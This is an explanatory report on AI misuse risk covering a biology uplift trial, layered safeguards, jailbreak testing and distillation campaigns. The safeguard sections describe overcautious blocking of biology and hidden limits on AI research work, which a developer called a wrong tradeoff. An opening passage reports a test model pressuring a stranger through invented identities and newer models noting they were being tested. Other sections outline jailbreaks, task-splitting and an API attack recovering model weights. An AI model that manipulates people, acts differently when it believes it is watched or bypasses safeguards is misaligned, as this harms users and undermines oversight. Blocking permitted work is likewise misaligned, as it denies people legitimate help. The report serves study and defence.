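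This was mainly a failure of the model's own behaviour, but it also bears on misuse. A model without safeguards used invented identities to put pressure on a stranger, which an attacker would once have had to do personally. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the model would add to what a given attacker could already do. Ordinary customers would also face the safeguards that the institute had removed. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often wrote that they were being tested. The improvement is hard to interpret because a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it.

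### Novices in a laboratory

The largest controlled trial of language-model assistance in biology ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used for research.

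| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

On the main measure, the people with models did slightly worse, but so few people finished that the result is weak evidence. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

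The other results lean towards a modest benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people would do 1.4 times as well on a typical task of this kind with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main measure. Still, it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what a beginner could do.

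It is unclear whether this result would carry over to a real attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly or combine the tasks into one project. But they also had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. The people who helped run the trial say in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that they don't know whether such experiments overstate or understate real-world effects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, partly funded the trial and had one seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

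### Why exam scores and bench results differ

The laboratory results surprised many people because models had been doing so well on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Models also help novices a great deal with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets where experts had also been tested.

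Experts usually write exam questions, so the questions already contain the relevant details in the right technical terms. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention, and cannot easily spot a wrong answer. Zhang found signs of this even in on-screen tasks, where models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that a written description does not.

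Errors also compound over a long project. For example, someone with a hypothetical 90% chance of getting each of five steps right would complete all five 59% of the time, while someone with a 60% chance at each step would do so only 8% of the time. An exam that grades the steps separately would show a much smaller gap between these two people than a laboratory project that requires all five.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that many failures could be traced to bad advice from the models. Many people had taken the trial as proof that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. In the DNA task, the original records showed that 56 people in the model group requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials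 and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and the 12 successes are 41% of that group.

The higher figure may overstate the participants' skill, since people who planned well were perhaps also more careful in their lab work. Still, the distinction matters for forecasts, because better models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can give someone practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), arguing that the simplest routes to biological harm need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers poor protection.

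Newer models still make serious planning mistakes. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tested whether models could design a piece of DNA for a scientific purpose and plan how to build it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 30.6%, and the other systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. Even with ten attempts at each task, the best system left 14 of 50 unsolved. Beginners depend most on the models' advice and are the least able to catch such errors, which a trained biologist might notice.

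### Old models and rare events

By December 2026, even the newest model in the Cambridge trial was about sixteen months old. Such slow trials don't fit the companies' release schedules, and GovAI's essay recommends running a new one about every six months. It identifies a shortage of skilled people, more than money, as the main barrier. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a faster study, which tested a model before its release with 527 teams of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Trials with experienced biologists in the lab would be harder to run but may matter more, because someone who already knows the basics can ask better questions and has less left to learn.

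A larger effect in a future trial would not raise the danger proportionally. Forecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. In Righetti's calculation, making a virus is only one of the conditions for an outbreak.

Nobody has publicly traced an epidemic to a person who used a language model, but this is very weak evidence about the size of the risk. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or small group is 0.15% without extra help from AI and 1.0% with it. The probability of four years in a row without such an epidemic would be 99.4% if the true figure were 0.15%, and 96.1% if it were 1.0%. Even at 13%, the top of his range, four years without one would be more likely than not. The lack of a known case since ChatGPT appeared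 in late 2022 therefore can't show which estimate is closer, especially as the models of the first years were much weaker.

Fraud and hacking are common enough that a real change would show up in a year or two of good records. Measuring how much of that change AI caused would require data from victims and police as well as AI providers, including data on attacks that didn't involve a model.

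## Safeguards on models open to the public

The amount of misuse a public release adds depends heavily on the share of harmful attempts that the provider stops. Providers cannot interview millions of users, so they rely on safeguards, a series of automatic checks and account rules. Each check uses different information and misses different kinds of misuse.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find a weakness in a hospital's appointment system and write a program that exploits it. The same request, word for word, could come from someone the hospital hired to test its defences or from someone planning to extort money from it.

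The provider first considers what it knows about the account. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic uses "trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting in which the Astra model refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that look risky. But a new account has little history, and someone with a stolen API key inherits the customer's good record. Programmes that verify identity and purpose can go further.

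An input classifier then checks the request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier in GPT-5.6 checks only whether a message concerns hacking or dangerous biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model identifies what kind of threat the message poses, if any. Because an input classifier runs before the model answers, it can miss a request that sounds harmless but leads to a dangerous reply.

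The next safeguard is the model itself, which may refuse. It has the whole conversation to work from and is usually more capable in the subject than a small classifier, but it can't verify what users say about themselves. OpenAI tested this layer on its own with difficult biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of the most severe prompts and needlessly refused 1.1% of harmless ones. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, were 95.8% and 8.3%. The newer model therefore obstructed harmless biology work much less often, but was slightly less safe without the other layers.

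If the model answers, an output classifier checks the text as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. GPT-5.6 Sol also has classifiers that check its activations, the numbers it computes internally. When these classifiers suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer and runs another check to determine whether to continue. The provider cannot tell from any of these checks what the user will do with an answer that passes.

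Checking both prompts and answers catches more than checking either alone, but the gain is limited because the two checks apparently miss many of the same cases. On a deliberately hard set of biology cases, OpenAI's monitoring caught 87.7% from the prompts, 89.7% from the answers and 94.8% overall. If the two checks made unrelated mistakes and either could flag a case, they would have caught 98.7%. The gap was wider for hacking, where the checks caught 74.9% and 79.8% separately and 80.6% overall, compared with the roughly 95% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

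Later, automated systems look for patterns across conversations. They might find that the same user asked about three other hospitals the day before, which no check on a single message could reveal. By then the user may already have the program, and the provider can search only its own records.

OpenAI can respond to a suspicious account by monitoring it more closely, blocking more of its requests, inviting the user to apply for vetted access, or suspending or banning the account. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. A banned user can still open a new account under a different name, but referral to the authorities can lead to action against the person. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to notify government counterparts when it identifies significant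 patterns of misuse.

### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are rare, which makes even an accurate classifier wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

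95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

or roughly one in a hundred. Catching every harmful request would raise this only to 1%. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% would raise it to almost 9%, because nearly all the flags come from the harmless group.

A provider that banned an account after one flag would therefore punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. Refusing only the flagged request would do innocent users much less harm. A second check can make flags more reliable. If another classifier examined the 10,095 flagged requests, again caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirmed 1% of the others, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests would remain flagged, so nearly half of the flags would be right. This works only if the second classifier doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

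Counting flags per account also helps less than one might expect, because an honest virologist who asks about viruses every day may collect more flags than a careful criminal.

Each flag is based on a score, and the provider chooses how high the score must be before the system acts. A lower threshold blocks more requests, both harmful and harmless. Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests the "safety margin".

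### How well the strongest classifiers hold up

Anthropic's researchers have published the most detailed test results for classifiers of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. A model generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic can rewrite the list and generate new examples when threats change. The first version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it awkward to use in a commercial product.

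*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an updated version of that design with three successors. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts a failure as serious if a tester used one method to get answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

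| Design | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| An internal probe, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

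The last design needs so little compute because its probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For a mid-sized open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for even a small separate language model. In a month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of Claude's real traffic to the separate classifier. The system then combined the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

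Testers spent about 1,700 hours on this final system and found no method that answered all eight questions in the required detail. The one serious failure took 30 hours to find. The improvement in cost is beyond doubt, but it is less certain that the final design is stronger than the others. At the oldest design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts working outside the paid testing programme also defeated the third design completely, although the programme's own testers had not.

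A successful attack may also leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on the older design cut a model's accuracy on a difficult science exam from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. This difference is a bad sign, since attackers can look for methods that do less damage.

### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute has tried to break the safeguards of most leading developers, measuring how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours for biological misuse, between two systems released six months apart. The institute had still broken the safeguards of every system it had tested, though it expects that a novice would need far longer than its specialists.

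Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, reported that his team took about five hours to break one model's biological safeguards, but only about ten minutes to break the same model's safeguards on other harmful topics. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) attributes the progress to companies' spending on safeguards. In a public attack competition, differences in models' ability explained only about 10% of the differences in their resistance, so smarter models are not necessarily safer.

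Results on hacking have been less encouraging. The institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, The Decoder reported. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it received, but the institute expected to find more like them.

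These times don't form a single trend, because they cover different subjects and the testers keep improving their methods. For GPT-5.6 the institute also had help that no criminal would get, including the safety monitor's written reasoning and immediate notice of what the classifiers had flagged. The provider may also ban real attackers while they experiment. But seven hours is little time for a criminal group that expects to steal millions, so protection depends heavily on how quickly the provider notices and repairs the weakness.

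An independent comparison shows how much protection differs between companies. The nonprofit FAR.AI attacked four models with an automated toolkit and estimated what an attacker using it would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that worked on all the tested subjects cost $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found nothing that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for them, if there is one, above $14,000. GPT-5.6 Sol did well here but badly against the British institute because FAR.AI recombined known techniques, while the institute's specialists developed attacks for that particular system.

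An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so the least protected model with a dangerous ability limits what safeguards on the others can achieve. The institute expects that as it becomes cheaper to build a model with a given dangerous ability, some poorly protected model will eventually have it. It still argues for strong safeguards on the most capable models, because they delay that moment and give defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer".

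### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the user was notified and received an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of an outright refusal. The classifiers also flagged suspected distillation. A small group of approved organisations got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

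Routing makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the provider can flag more requests. It also fits the idea of added uplift, because attackers gain little from the answer of a model they can already use. Anthropic used this latitude with Fable, whose safeguards took effect in just under 5% of sessions. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic refused 0.05% of requests. Sessions contain many requests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Fable's safeguards clearly interrupted far more people.

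For security work, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as making ransomware
- high-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as breaking into a client's network to test it
- low-risk uses of the same mixed kind, such as finding flaws that other models can find too
- benign uses, such as debugging and installing security fixes

The hospital request belongs in the high-risk group, where the difference between a professional and a criminal is who is asking and who gave permission. A classifier can't tell either from the text, so Anthropic blocks such requests for all Fable users until it has better ways to limit them to people it trusts. It also blocks many low-risk requests as part of the safety margin.

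Much of the burden of these safeguards falls on honest security researchers. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that the cautious settings might send some legitimate work to the weaker model. The settings soon became stricter, after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that stopped their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable had revealed, so the new classifier inconvenienced ordinary programmers to block a fairly minor bypass.

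Biologists fared worse, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic did not trust its classifiers to separate medical research from weapons research, and it argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut rerouted biology requests by about 85%. People could now use Fable to interpret laboratory results or study for an exam. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still rerouted, so the scientists with the most to gain from a stronger model could not use it for their work.

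Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still advises against using any Fable model, including Fable 5.2, for professional biology research. When classifiers flag a request, the conversation now switches to Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking. The classifiers check files, search results and saved memories as well as the user's message, so a document written by someone else can trigger the switch. In some categories, including biology, customers pay even when the system blocks a request before producing any output. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but customers also pay when the classifiers block a request by mistake.

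Users can work around a switch they know about, but at launch Fable also limited some work on developing advanced AI models without making the limits visible. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the restrictions visible. Hidden restrictions are particularly harmful in research, because a scientist measuring the model's performance may publish a result that describes the safeguard instead.

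Better training can reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But it warned before the release that Astra's extra checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security.

### When customers train the model

Fine-tuning services create a different problem because they let customers change the weights that a model's refusals depend on. Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of support conversations in which the assistant always does what the user asks. Training adjusts the weights to make such replies more likely, and nothing in the examples rewards the model for keeping its tendency to refuse. Its refusals can weaken even though every example was harmless and the company had no bad intentions. A malicious customer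 can choose examples to weaken them deliberately.

A provider can screen the training data before training starts. A classifier reads the examples, and the provider rejects a set that contains, say, instructions for making weapons. Screening stops crude attempts, but the provider still can't reliably predict how a large set of individually acceptable examples will change a model, because the danger may lie in their combined effect.

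Testing the finished model addresses that problem more directly. The provider sends the same forbidden requests to the model before and after the customer's training. If the model refused 98% of them before and only 70% after, the provider can withhold the new version or train it further on examples of proper refusals. The provider should also test harmless requests, since training on refusals can make a model refuse too much. These tests cover only the requests their designers thought of, and the provider has to repeat them each time a customer trains a new version.

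The provider can also keep running its separate input and output classifiers, because the customer's training does not alter them. Classifiers that read the model's activations are less reliable after fine-tuning. OpenAI trains these separately for each of its models because activation patterns differ between models, so a classifier built for the original model may work less well on a customer's version. The UK AI Security Institute warns that fine-tuning access may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. The provider can still withdraw the altered model, whereas someone who downloads a model can switch off all of these protections.

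### Monitoring and privacy

To look for misuse across conversations, a developer has to keep them. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through other companies' platforms. It says it will not train models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. It records each time an employee looks at the data, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

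These rules limit what Anthropic does with the conversations, but a law firm or hospital still has to accept that another company holds its confidential material for a month, when a thief might steal it or a court might demand it. Nearly all the stored requests will be harmless, with 99,999 for every harmful one at the rate in the earlier example.

A less intrusive policy would be to run the classifiers as each request arrives and keep only what they flag. This would protect most users' privacy, but it would leave no record of the attacks the classifiers missed, which investigators most need to study. Anthropic also uses the stored data to find and correct false alarms, so some of the people who lose privacy may later have less of their work blocked. Keeping data for thirty days is still a compromise, because the provider will have only the last third of a three-month project on record unless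 something prompted it to look earlier.

### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

A person can also split a harmful project into questions that a student might ask, get an acceptable answer to each, and combine the answers to do harm. Classifiers applied to a whole conversation can catch some of this, and reviews across conversations can catch more. OpenAI has expanded the context that its monitoring systems use for accounts it considers high-risk.

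OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a long chain of successful steps. A serious cyberattack may take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and an attacker who needs a new trick for each one will probably fail somewhere. If each of 20 steps had a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, all 20 would get past only 12% of the time. But this calculation assumes that every step looks suspicious. If 17 of them look like ordinary programming, only three have to get past the safeguards, and the chance rises to 73%. A universal jailbreak that works on all the steps would remove most of the remaining protection.

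The attacker can also use several accounts, or send different parts to different companies, as some of the people in OpenAI's misuse reports did. Dividing a project takes some skill, because the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for, notice when an answer is wrong and fit the results together. A beginner may not manage this without the help that the safeguards block, but an expert often can.

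## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

A company that wants to copy a rival's frontier model by distillation can also spread harmless-looking requests over many accounts. In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on answers collected from another, called the teacher. Distillation is common and often legitimate, since developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The dispute is over companies that secretly copy a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

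### From prompts to a trained student

A distiller begins by choosing prompts. A company whose model is bad at repairing software might write 100,000 repair tasks, or take them from customers' conversations with its own model. It sends each task to the teacher and saves the answer, along with the chain of thought if that is available. Then it filters the answers. A program can run the repaired code and discard every answer that fails a test, and simple rules can remove duplicates and refusals. Where no automatic test exists, as with legal advice, a person or another model has to judge the answers.

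The company then trains the student to make the teacher's answers more probable. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer consisting of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, training reduces this loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) × Σₜ log p_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the student's weights, and p_θ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. If the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 to the tokens of a three-token answer, the loss is 1.07. If training raises these to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.85, the loss falls to 0.53. Most of the improvement comes from the second token, which had the lowest probability before training.

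The technique that gave distillation its name uses more information than the teacher's answers alone. In the version Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so it also learns which alternatives were nearly as likely. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, points out in his newsletter Interconnects that companies can't do this through an API, because providers don't return all the probabilities. He prefers to call today's practice "training on synthetic data." Training on a strong teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that researchers can't easily predict.

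The chain of thought is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer. Anthropic found that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of the reasoning (reported in 许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). Students can therefore still learn a good deal from summaries.

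### Using the teacher as a grader

A strong model can also act as the teacher in reinforcement learning, in which the student tries a task repeatedly and training favours the attempts that score well. The teacher grades each attempt against a list of criteria. Suppose four attempts score 9, 6, 5 and 4, for an average of 6. A simple method multiplies each attempt's effect on the student's weights by its score minus the average, which is +3, 0, −1 and −2. The first attempt becomes more likely and the last two less likely. The student learns to produce answers that the teacher grades highly, without training on any answers the teacher wrote.

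Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek sent Claude grading tasks of this kind. A grade may be only a few tokens long, so hiding the teacher's reasoning does little to prevent this use. However, most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the student's own attempts, which a distiller can't get from someone else's model. Lambert therefore expected distillation to matter less as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. He also doubted that DeepSeek had used Claude as a live grader during training, because the company had spread its requests over so many accounts.

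### Recovering weights from token probabilities

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that falls between distillation and theft of the weights. For less than $20, the researchers used API responses to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

The method relies on a fact about the last step of a language model. The model has computed a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, and multiplies it by a table of weights, *W*, that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the list of logits:

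*z* = *W* *h*

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while *d* is only a few thousand, so the logits can't vary freely. If there were three tokens and *d* were 2, each list of logits would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. Someone who collected enough points would notice this and conclude that *d* is 2.

With a real model, the researchers collect more than *d* lists of logits and put them in a table. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that finds how many independent directions a set of data has. That number is *d*, and the directions give *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues found that *d* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found *d* for the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

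The APIs gave log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. An attacker could use both features to work out the complete list of logits. Carlini and colleagues warned the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The attack could not recover the deeper layers, which hold most of the weights and do most of the computation, so nobody could have used it to run a copy of the models.

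### What Anthropic found

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, mainly its reasoning, coding and use of software tools. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with those of unrelated customers.

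Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A per-user limit would therefore have missed most of the copying, unless it was low enough to disrupt many honest customers. Some accounts may have sent far more than the average, but a later campaign had a similar pattern. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes a June letter to two senators in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory. They used almost 25,000 accounts, so the average account sent about 26 requests a day.

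By September, Anthropic had traced new campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and published counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column of the table gives a rough daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
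| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account, a rate that is much easier to notice. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

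These counts are a better measure of the companies' effort than of how much training data they obtained. In one ten-day period, for instance, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software, which helps a competitor but isn't distillation.

Several companies used their own customers' requests to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded requests for its Kimi model to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, and saved some of them for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. That averages fewer than six requests a day per account, and the prompts came from people doing real work. DeepSeek did something similar with selected programmers. Xiaomi instead replayed its customers' saved conversations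 through Claude, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of a new model partly to gather those conversations.

Users had no reason to expect these companies to pass on their requests. The relayed material included names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords, some from users of services popular in Europe and the United States. One person, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought they were asking Kimi to analyse camera footage of an individual, but the footage went to an American company.

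A laboratory can also copy a model without querying it directly. SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Anthropic believes that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reselling service, offering only Anthropic and OpenAI models, to collect customers' prompts and the models' responses. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers purchased conversations the harder problem, because direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop. A provider that looks only for suspicious requests will miss purchased conversations, because they come from genuine customers and are sold later.

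Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. This is fairly strong evidence of who sent the requests, though Anthropic holds most of the records and competes with the companies it accuses.

### The US advisory and the Reuters review

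On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued advisory AA26-251A on distillation by Chinese companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok among their targets since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5. If the accusation is true, even the strongest public safeguards did not keep Fable's answers out of a rival's training data.

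The agencies also said that the companies avoid detection by spreading requests over accounts, cloud providers and services that remove identifying details, and by switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Resellers known as "transfer stations" provide much of the access at a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying the government directed them.

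*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, job notices, and company and government documents. The review found that much of the practice is quite open. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

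A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies because they can pay once for the answer to a difficult question, then use it repeatedly to train their own models. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

The review shows that the technique is widespread and respectable among Chinese engineers. It provides less evidence about the secret campaigns, because a university team that openly publishes its use of 5,000 answers is very different from a company that runs thousands of false accounts.

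### How much of China's progress it explains

The three US agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also disputed DeepSeek's claim of a $5.6 million training cost, saying it left out the data DeepSeek had obtained through distillation. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's commerce ministry rejected the American charges as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

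Lambert used Anthropic's February figures to estimate how much the companies benefited. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next major model. If each of Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, those two companies together collected roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert helped build, used about 20 billion tokens in the comparable stage of training, and he considered ten times that amount reasonable. Moonshot and MiniMax could therefore have improved their models noticeably.

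They could also have done it cheaply. At $15 per million tokens, the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output in early 2025, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost about $2 million to $6 million, and resellers charge less. Lambert sees distillation largely as a way for companies that can't buy enough chips to rent computing power.

Even so, he did not consider it crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities. They still had to work out which answers helped, and their published research showed excellent reinforcement learning systems. He also rejected the idea that a student model must always lag behind its teacher. At one point the mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus line, which he attributed largely to good distillation inside Anthropic.

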